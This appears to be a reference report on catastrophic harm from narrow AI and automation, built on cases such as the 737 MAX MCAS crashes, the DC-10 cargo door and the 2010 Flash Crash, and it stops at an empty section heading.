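# Catastrophic harm from narrow AI and its misuse, compared with failures in aviation, finance, infrastructure and government

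## What counts as narrow AI, misuse and catastrophe

Narrow AI is software that does one kind of task, such as trimming an aircraft, trading shares, scoring benefit claims or proposing molecules to a chemist. General-purpose AI, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many unrelated tasks. Narrow systems have been used for decades in aviation, finance and public administration, and some of them, or the people running them, have done serious harm. But aircraft crashed and markets collapsed long before this software existed, so in each case it is unclear whether the software brought a new kind of danger or an old failure happened again on newer equipment.

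Settling that doubt requires a comparator, which is an earlier or parallel failure of the same kind in which software played little or no part. It also requires terms with fixed meanings, and "AI" is the most loosely used term in the debate.

### Fixed rules, learned models and permission to act

Arguments over whether something "is AI" tend to run together how software arrives at an output and what happens to the output afterwards.

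A fixed-rule program follows instructions that a person wrote. A thermostat, for example, switches the boiler on below 18 degrees, and anyone who wonders why the boiler came on can look up the rule. To build a learned model, developers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule or, in a large model, can read it in full.

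Learned models fail differently from short lists of rules. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe image classifiers that do well on ordinary test pictures but mislabel a picture after someone changes a single pixel. They favour the explanation that the model relies on patterns that help to sort pictures but that people cannot see, so an attacker can alter those patterns without visibly altering the picture. A good test score is therefore weaker reassurance for a learned model than for a short list of rules.

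They also describe an older example from the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which adjusted their own settings using incoming data. During a long calm stretch, the data carried too little information to determine the right settings, so the settings drifted until the machinery began to swing back and forth. The swings supplied new information, the controller corrected itself, and the swings stopped. Engineers called this "bursting". Simple controllers with fixed settings had not had this problem, and engineers could not predict it because it appeared only when the controller was running the real plant.

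Some software only gives advice that a person approves or rejects, while other software acts and people find out later. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats this as a wide spectrum between human and machine control. A system's place on that spectrum does not depend on whether it uses machine learning. The flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX followed fixed rules but could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilots' approval, while a learned model that marks suspicious spots on a scan leaves the decision to a radiologist.

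A system's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and decides what it may do. Much depends on that decision, since Williams and Yampolskiy hold that the harm current AI can do is "limited to power that we put directly in their control". This seems right for narrow AI, except that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. A clerk who approves every recommendation has handed the decision to the system, even if the organisation formally assigns it to the clerk.

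A common objection is that many of the famous cases "were not AI". The 737 MAX software followed fixed rules, and so did Robodebt, the Australian scheme that used an averaging formula to claim debts from welfare recipients. Critics can fairly call these cases of bad engineering and bad government, and a common legal definition partly supports them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, describes an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which an averaging formula probably does not do.

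Without these cases, though, the study would miss some of the failures that official inquiries have examined most closely. They also show what happens when an organisation gives software authority over people and then stops checking it, which can happen whether or not the software learned from data. A study restricted to learned models would exclude the best evidence on whether learning makes a difference.

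Counting fixed-rule automation as narrow AI also has a drawback, which is easier to overlook. Because such automation is old, a collection made up mostly of fixed-rule cases would almost guarantee the conclusion that nothing is new. That conclusion would reveal little about learned models, whose failures can be hard to foresee even for the people who built them. This report uses a broad sense of "narrow AI" that includes fixed-rule automation, but each case needs a label for the kind of software involved, and conclusions about learned models must be based on cases that involve them.

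The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is easier to draw. SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which is close to what "general-purpose" means here. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents involved general-purpose models, so they don't count as cases here.

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) starts from the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. It defines misuse as the unethical use of a system, of which malicious use is the clearest case. It defines an accident as harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road.

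They argue that this pair leaves out structural risk, which is harm that arises from how a technology changes incentives and competition, without a single culprit or fault. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians disagree about how much the railways mattered, but the example still illustrates structural risk because the trains could run exactly as designed, with nobody misusing them, and make war more likely.

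A risk is structural if the danger would have stayed roughly the same had any one person behaved differently. If most of the danger would have gone away had an engineer been more careful or a criminal lacked access, the case is one of accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

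Reckless operation does not fit neatly into these categories, as an example from Zwetsloot and Dafoe shows. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed its vision system, which would have made the crash a plain accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote a year later that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

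Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the story to show the force of incentives, and those incentives clearly existed. But what the engineers knew also matters. Nobody at Uber wanted anyone to die, but it was predictable that a car with its emergency brake switched off would not make an emergency stop. Somebody accepted a danger they had reason to know about, which is worse than an accident but not as bad as an attack.

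In a forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant placed negligent but unintended disasters between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He is right about ordinary speech, but the ambiguity causes problems when incidents are counted. Williams and Yampolskiy examined 92 reports in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In two of those eight, the "malicious" party was a program (a video-game opponent that exploited a bug, and bots that fought over Wikipedia edits). They infer that most AI incidents happen by accident. They also cite a scheme that separates accidental from negligent failures, but they do not apply it to the 92 reports. Their count supports the claim that malice is rare in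 that database, but it does not show how many of the other 84 reports describe something an operator should have foreseen.

Here, *misuse* means using a system to do harm deliberately, or using it recklessly when the operator had reason to know that it was unfit. An *accident* is harm that neither the designer nor the operator intended and that nobody had warned them about. A narrower definition of misuse that requires intent would be just as coherent, but this one includes recklessness because there is often no record of people's motives, whereas test results, legal advice and complaints can show what they knew. A case can therefore move from accident to misuse when new documents emerge.

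Deliberate and reckless misuse need separate treatment because they call for different remedies. Keeping a dangerous tool away from criminals does not restrain a reckless company or ministry, which usually owns the tool lawfully. Regulation and legal liability might, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that the main obstacle to these within a country is usually that regulators lack money and skill.

### Two yardsticks for catastrophe

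"Catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Two published ones are useful, and they lie very far apart.

The lower threshold comes from SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held by the online AI law archive AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law covers only "frontier models", defined as foundation models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing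 operations.

This definition covers no narrow systems, so this report uses its numbers without its conditions. The numbers are a policy choice, and a California State Assembly analysis shows that an earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people. The "single incident" requirement slightly distorts the comparison because it suits a plane crash much better than a welfare scheme that harms people through individual letters sent over several years. The law also exempts lawful activity of the US federal government, but this report drops that exemption because it compares government failures too.

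The upper threshold is global catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, count an event that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic loss as a global catastrophe, but not one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately leave the definition vague between those points. Later writers have tended to replace the vague range with a single threshold. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more". Chin sets a similar threshold of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

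Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold is 200,000 times California's in deaths, though California also counts serious injuries, and 10,000 times California's in money. The crash of one full airliner passes California's threshold but falls far short of Bostrom and Cirkovic's. The past events they list as global catastrophes are wars, famines, plagues, genocides and tyrannies, with no machine failures among them. A claim that narrow AI is "catastrophic" can therefore be plainly true by one definition and far-fetched by the other, and a good deal of disagreement comes from people not saying which they mean.

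The size of the harm also depends on how many places a fault can reach at once. In his foreword to the same book, the astronomer Martin Rees recalls that the boiler explosions of the early steam age were horrible but could do only limited damage. Similarly, a fault in software that flies one aircraft can harm only the people on board and those underneath. The possible harm is greater when many organisations rely on the same software or model, known as monoculture, because one fault then hits all of them together.

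### Accidents that grow out of the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the standard account of why some technologies seem prone to disaster however hard people try to prevent it. His book *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984) opens with an everyday example, which Psych Safety retells in its summary, *Normal Accidents*. On the morning of a job interview, your coffee pot cracks, and you leave with your car keys locked inside, having lent out the spare. You can't borrow your neighbour's car because its generator is dead, and you can't take the bus because the drivers are on strike, so you miss the interview.

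Each of these failures is trivial and had a backup. Perrow blames two properties of the morning rather than any single failure, and he then looks for the same properties in power stations and aircraft.

One is *complex interaction*, in which parts of a system affect one another along paths that nobody planned or nobody can see at the time. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a breakdown in the middle holds up the work in an obvious way and has no strange effect at the far end. The other is *tight coupling*, in which one event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A tightly coupled system has little slack, a fixed order of steps, and no substitutes except those its designers built in. An interview at a fixed hour is tightly coupled, unlike an invitation to drop in some time this week.

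The properties vary independently, and Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* has examples of each combination. A dam is tightly coupled and linear, so if a part gives way, people may be unable to stop the failure, but they can understand it. A university is complex and loosely coupled, since people can reverse a bad decision or find another dean. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. Perrow expects such systems to have "normal accidents", which he calls normal because the system's design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four failures coincided. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, and three had happened before. Together they produced correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

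Perrow's theory explains less than its reputation suggests. He reviewed the best-known disasters after 1984, among them Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, and concluded that none was truly a system accident, because in each one people made large, avoidable mistakes. He puts the deaths at Bhopal at between 4,000 and 10,000, which is many times California's threshold but still within the range that Bostrom and Cirkovic rule out as too small. Killing thousands at once is hard, he adds, because a gas release also needs the right wind, a population nearby and no warning. The US government later counted 17 releases in America over 20 years that had the potential to become another Bhopal, and none did. Perrow's two dimensions therefore help to show why a failure spreads and why operators cannot stop it, but they do not show that the worst disasters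 come from bad luck in complicated systems, and they should not be used to excuse plain recklessness as inevitable.

Perrow's accidents begin with small failures that combine, but Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that accidents can happen without any. The trade magazine Control quoted her as saying, "Increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". In such cases the trouble lies in the design and in how the components interact. The thermostat would be an example if somebody mounted it beside a sunny window. Every part would work, and the thermostat would read the temperature correctly and follow its rule, but it would keep the boiler off while the pipes froze at the back of the house.

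Software can easily cause this sort of accident, because a program can do exactly what its specification requires when the specification rests on a wrong assumption about the world. The traditional remedy is redundancy, which means fitting a spare in case the first part breaks, but a second copy of the same program would make the same mistake at the same moment. Leveson therefore treats safety as "a control problem rather than a reliability problem" in a passage from her book that *System safety* (2018) reproduces. In her view, designers should work out what the system must never do and build in constraints that prevent it. This is more hopeful than the view of Perrow, who thought that some technologies should be abandoned. Investigators also have to stop tracing the chain of events somewhere, and Psych Safety's summary of *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson's 2004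 paper, notes that they usually stop at a convenient point. An accident report that blames the software or the pilot may therefore only show where the investigator stopped looking.

### The four questions

With these terms defined, the same questions can be asked of every case and its comparator. The questions are a test original to this reference and do not come from any law, standard or earlier study.

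1. **Is the route to harm new?** Retell the events with a clerk, a valve or a paper form in place of the software. If the story still works, the route is old.
2. **Is the harm larger or faster?** The measure is the comparator, and the two yardsticks show how large "larger" is.
3. **Can new people cause it?** This asks whether the software lets someone do harm who previously lacked the skill, money or rank.
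4. **Do existing safeguards fail against it?** A safeguard that somebody ignored or switched off has not failed in this sense. The question is whether inspection, licensing or the courts would have missed the harm even when they were working properly.

A yes to the second question alone would mean a worse version of a familiar danger. A yes to the first or fourth would be stronger evidence of a new category of danger, because experience with the older failures would then be a poor guide. Whether any case justifies a yes is disputed.

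The Uber crash is a simple case for testing these questions. Engineers under commercial pressure disabled a safety device, as people have done for as long as factory machines have had guards, so the route to harm was old. One person died, which is far below both yardsticks and no more than an ordinary car can do. The people responsible were professionals at a large company, and the software gave them no new reach. Only the fourth question is less clear-cut, because a regulator has to know that a car has an emergency brake setting before it can forbid anyone to turn it off.

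## Flight software acting on a false sensor reading

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases, fixed-rule flight software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) received a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a rival from scratch, so it put larger engines on the existing 737, a design from the 1960s. This account comes largely from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and its tone is prosecutorial, but it draws on Boeing's internal emails and interviews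 with the managers involved.

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new engines further forward and higher than the old ones. When the nose pointed steeply up, the engine casings also produced lift, and the aircraft handled differently from earlier 737s. Too steep an angle leads to a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift.

Boeing's solution was MCAS, which read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from a small vane on the side of the fuselage. The MAX has two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle passed a set limit, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first intended this for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The aircraft did not yet meet the handling rules for stalls, so in March 2016 two senior managers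 approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. As a result, a false reading shortly after take-off could trigger a large stabiliser movement.

Pilots could stop the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which tilt the stabiliser back. But about five seconds after they let go, MCAS would start again if the vane still showed a high angle. This would do little harm with a working vane, because its reading falls as the nose falls, but a faulty vane keeps showing the same high angle however far the nose drops. The original program did not limit how many times MCAS could repeat. The program met its specification throughout, as in the accidents Leveson describes.

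### The flight before, and the two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack vane to a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX. Its readings were wrong by 21 degrees (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). On the flight to Jakarta that evening, the captain's control column immediately began to shake, the standard stall warning, and airspeed and altitude warnings appeared. When he retracted the flaps, the MCAS flight software began pushing the nose down. Neither pilot had heard of MCAS.

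The crew were lucky that an off-duty pilot was riding in the cockpit's spare seat. He recognised what was happening, and the crew followed his instructions to throw two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They adjusted the tail by hand for most of the remaining flight and landed safely.

The captain then recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light for the control system in the aircraft's log, but he left out the shaking column, the stabiliser's movements and the use of the cut-out switches. The next crew therefore could not learn from the log how his crew had solved the problem.

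The aircraft took off the next morning as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to bring it back up. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Pilots learn a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and it uses the same cut-out switches. But in the textbook fault the stabiliser keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot trimmed back. The faulty vane also caused a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings, and the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. Indonesia's investigators, quoted in The Independent, concluded that this omission "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems".

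The MAX was supposed to display a cockpit alert when its two vanes disagreed, which would have helped the pilots. But the software supplier had tied the alert to an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to leave the repair until 2020. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked.

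The software was one of several things at fault. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* summarises the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report, which include the incomplete log and the reliance on a single vane. Investigators also found that the mechanic's photographs of his sensor work showed a different aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later revoked the certificate of the Florida firm that had rebuilt the vane. These lapses were serious, but poor repairs and incomplete logbook entries happen every year. Airliner designers are supposed to allow for them, but Boeing designed MCAS with very little margin for such errors.

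Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left angle-of-attack vane began giving false readings soon after take-off. The flight software, MCAS, triggered four times in about six minutes. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the engines stayed at take-off power and that the crew found it harder, and eventually impossible, to hold the nose up. All 157 people on board died.

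This crew should have known about MCAS, because Boeing had described it to airlines the previous November. According to the flight data in Ethiopia's preliminary report, they threw the cut-out switches, but the tail was already so far out of position, and the aircraft flying so fast, that they could not move the tail by hand. They then appear to have restored the electric power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down a final time.

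Investigators disagree about how much the crew's actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report names MCAS alone as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected that a bird had most likely knocked the vane off, and that Boeing had told every operator about MCAS four months earlier. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* also quotes the board's view that the procedures of the time would have let the crew recover, but notes that regulators had required written instructions for pilots and no formal training. This crew had not been drilled, and a well-drilled one could probably have saved the aircraft.

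### What Boeing and the FAA knew

Boeing had promised airlines that their 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would owe a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so close to $400 million was at stake with one customer.

MCAS, a new flight-control function, threatened that promise. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing trim system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the more powerful version. The House committee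 could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. (The Indonesian investigators give the assumption as three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.) The test result appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to share it with the FAA, airlines or pilots, and the committee found no sign that it had.

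In 2015, one employee raised the system's dependence on a single vane. After a test flight in 2016, another asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but said that pilots fighting MCAS might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is roughly what happened on both flights.

Delegated certification was part of the problem. The FAA delegates much of the work of checking a new design to the manufacturer's own employees. At Boeing they are called Authorized Representatives, and they act for the FAA while Boeing pays them. This makes sense because the people who understand an aircraft best usually work for the company that makes it, but it fails if they keep bad news inside the company. At least four representatives knew about the 10-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39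 per cent of the representatives who answered said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own engineers, though its two main examples did not involve MCAS. In one, managers sided with Boeing against the recommendation of 18 FAA officials on protecting the MAX's rudder cable if an engine bursts. In the other, Boeing removed copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks against lightning. The FAA's Boeing office rejected that change in February 2019, and managers reversed the decision a week later. Both cases suggest that the regulator gave way too readily. With MCAS, however, FAA engineers mostly lacked the information that might have led them to object.

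That excuse was no longer valid after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

### Accident or misuse

The airlines operated these aircraft in the everyday sense, but they had no say in what MCAS could do and did not know it existed before the first crash. Boeing decided what the system could do, so whether the crashes count as misuse depends mainly on what Boeing had reason to know.

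There is a fair case for calling the Lion Air crash an accident. Nobody at Boeing wanted it, and the company's test pilots, who cared about the danger, discounted the concerns raised in 2016. Knowledge was also scattered. The chief project engineer told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one vane, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. These could be the gradual lapses common in large companies under deadline pressure, and some critics now see the same pattern at AI developers.

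An accident as defined here, however, is harm that nobody had warned about, and Boeing's own staff had raised each element of the Lion Air crash. The company also relied on pilots to rescue the aircraft from an MCAS failure while withholding MCAS's existence from them. The crash therefore narrowly counts as misuse, as a case of recklessness.

The Ethiopian crash is a clearer case because by then Boeing and the FAA both knew that one failed vane could bring down an airliner. In their defence, 15 crashes over decades is less than one a year, and they expected a software fix within months. But they were in effect betting passengers' lives, without the passengers' knowledge, that the fix would arrive before another sensor failed.

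US prosecutors brought a narrower case. In 2021 they charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed not to prosecute if it paid a settlement and improved its compliance. They concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that plea deal, and in May 2025 the Justice Department presented a new one that required no plea (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). It included $444.5 million for the families, a $243.6 million fine and $455 million for compliance and safety programmes (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). O'Connor thought the deal failed to secure "the necessary accountability" but held that he had no power to refuse it, and he dismissed the charge that November. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March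 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

One court ruling bears on recklessness. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), the families' lawyer writes that they proved in court that the 346 dead were victims of Boeing's crime, because honest disclosure would have led to pilot training that prevented both crashes. He represents one side, but the judge who made that ruling also called the crime possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". No individual has gone to prison, and a jury acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

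The civil trials provide little evidence about blame, because Boeing stopped contesting it. Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that the company accepted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court, leaving juries to decide only the amounts. They awarded $28.45 million in November 2025 and $49.5 million in May 2026. A third award, of $29 million, followed in August (CP24, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*, 2026). Most other claims ended in confidential settlements. Two suits from the Ethiopian crash remained open and none from the Lion Air crash, according to Newsbeast's *Η Boeing καταδικάστηκε να καταβάλει 29 εκατομμύρια δολάρια στη χήρα*.

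### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 blew open as the aircraft climbed over Windsor, Ontario. Cabin pressure holds many aircraft doors shut, but this one opened outwards and depended on latches. A baggage handler could force the outside handle closed when the latches had not fully engaged. Once the hold lost its air, the pressure in the cabin above broke part of the floor and damaged the control cables that ran through it to the tail. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had used a simulator to practise steering a DC-10 with its engines. He landed at Detroit, and everyone survived.

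The NTSB asked for a lock that nobody could force and for vents in the cabin floor. FAA staff prepared an airworthiness directive, which is a mandatory order. But the agency's head, John Shaffer, informally agreed with the president of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division that the manufacturer would instead send airlines service bulletins, which were not mandatory. Two weeks after Windsor, Dan Applegate, an engineer at the subcontractor Convair, wrote a memo to his managers about the door, which Convair had built. He warned that more doors would inevitably open and that he expected this usually to destroy the aircraft. Convair worried about who would pay for changes and did not pass the warning on.

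On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door minutes after leaving Paris. The factory's records showed the door modifications as complete, but workers had never fitted one of the parts. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control of the tail, and 346 people died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined.

| | DC-10 cargo door | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Windsor, then Applegate's memo | The 2012 simulator test, questions from staff, the flight to Jakarta, then the Lion Air crash |
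| **Regulator** | Accepted an informal promise in place of an order | Issued a mandatory order after Lion Air, which told pilots what to do and left MCAS unchanged |
| **Delay** | Almost 21 months from Windsor to Paris | One day from the flight to Jakarta to the first crash, then just over four months to the second |
| **Remedy** | Compulsory changes to the door, then stronger or vented floors in wide-body aircraft | Worldwide grounding, new software and simulator training |

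In 1972 the FAA failed to make a sound repair compulsory. In November 2018 it did use its legal powers over the MAX, but only to have pilots compensate for the fault. Neither its directive nor Boeing's first bulletin mentioned MCAS by name.

Both near misses ended well because of who happened to be in the cockpit, but they left very different evidence. The missing cargo door was hard to overlook, and federal investigators examined that aircraft. After the flight to Jakarta, the aircraft was intact, and the only evidence anyone read was a few lines in a log. The captain could have written more, so the software was not the only reason the record was so thin. Still, it is easier to return an aircraft to service when throwing a switch makes the fault disappear than when the fuselage has a hole in it.

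A similar problem affected the 2016 redesign. Boeing made MCAS far more powerful by changing the software, so the officials approving the manual had no new part to ask about. This is the best argument that software made a difference here, but the route to harm was not new. An electrical fault can also drive a stabiliser the wrong way, which is why pilots already had a checklist for it.

The comparison shows little that is new on two of the other questions. The death tolls match, and both lie between the two yardsticks for catastrophe. Aircraft engineers and managers were responsible in both cases, and their reach was no greater in the MAX case. The second MAX crash followed the first much sooner than Paris followed Windsor, but this compares only two intervals, and chance sensor failures determined the length of the MAX one.

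It is harder to settle whether existing safeguards failed. Boeing and the FAA said the MAX had complied with the regulations, and the House committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the regulations were defective. On that reading, certification failed even where people followed the rules. But the weakness was decades older than MCAS, since the DC-10 was also certified and its manufacturer's employees had also done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

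### Repairs, and the role of outside investigators

China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. The new MCAS software compares the readings from both vanes and stays off if they differ markedly. It pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the column. Pilots now train for the failure in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

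In December 2020 Congress changed certification to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and to give the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The FAA still delegates work to those employees, and some of the earlier problems persisted. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, and in September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1 million fine for violations that, Newsmax reports, included interfering with the independence of safety officials.

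Much of what the public knows about the two crashes comes from investigators who worked for neither Boeing nor the FAA. Under Annex 13 of the international civil aviation convention, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and other countries may send accredited representatives. Australia did so for the Lion Air crash, as the ATSB describes in *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737*. The lead investigators may still be lenient with their own side, but other governments can object publicly. Indonesian investigators criticised an Indonesian airline as well as Boeing. When Ethiopian investigators wrote little about the crew in their report, the US and French agencies published their own comments.

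Accident investigation is slow. Indonesia issued its final report almost a year after the Lion Air crash and seven months after flight 302 crashed. But within days of the Lion Air crash, the recorder data had pointed to the bad vane and the moving tail, early enough for Boeing and the FAA to issue warnings in November. Investigators can also only recommend a remedy, not impose one. In 1972 the NTSB correctly identified the danger in the DC-10's cargo door lock and cabin floor, but it was still up to Shaffer, the FAA administrator, to decide whether to require changes.

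## Trading programs that react to one another

The 737 MAX failure involved one program acting on a false reading, whereas trading programs act on prices and volumes that come largely from other programs. A market can therefore fail even when every program in it follows its instructions. American markets failed in roughly this way on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash. Share prices fell 5 to 6 per cent in under five minutes, to lows 9 to 10 per cent below the morning's opening, and most recovered within about half an hour. No news explained the fall or the recovery.

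### A program that sold by volume

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). At 2:32 that afternoon, with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. The staffs did not name the seller, but according to CNNMoney it was widely reported to be the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

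The company used a fixed-rule program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule is reasonable on most days, because heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. On 6 May much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold very little for long. These firms began passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.

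The program's rule took no account of the difference between this churning and real demand:

sales this minute = 0.09 × volume last minute

Suppose 20,000 contracts are traded in a minute, and the program then sells 9% of that number, or 1,800. If fast traders resell each contract once, volume doubles to 40,000 and the program sells 3,600, even though no one new has decided to hold any contracts.

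The program's own sales also count as volume. Let B be everyone else's ordinary volume, and let k be the number of times a contract from the program changes hands before it reaches somebody who keeps it. Then:

sales next minute = 0.09 × (B + k × sales this minute)

With B at 20,000, the program's sales settle at these levels:

| Times each contract changes hands (k) | Program's sales per minute |
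|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,980 |
| 5 | about 3,270 |
| 10 | 18,000 |
| 12 | never settle, and grow every minute |

The tipping point is 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low, an average of 2,700 a minute, so the loop probably sped up the selling without making it accelerate uncontrollably.

Selling so quickly was enough to cause harm. On 6 May the company sold the whole order in about 20 minutes. The previous year it had made another very large sale using both people and programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

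Few traders were willing to hold that many contracts. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined exchange records for more than 15,000 accounts. They found that the 16 busiest middlemen, whom they class as high-frequency traders, never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. Slower middlemen never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the low, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices fell further. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

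The fall in futures prices spread to individual shares because traders were buying the cheap futures and selling the matching shares. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled those trades.

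### Five seconds without trading

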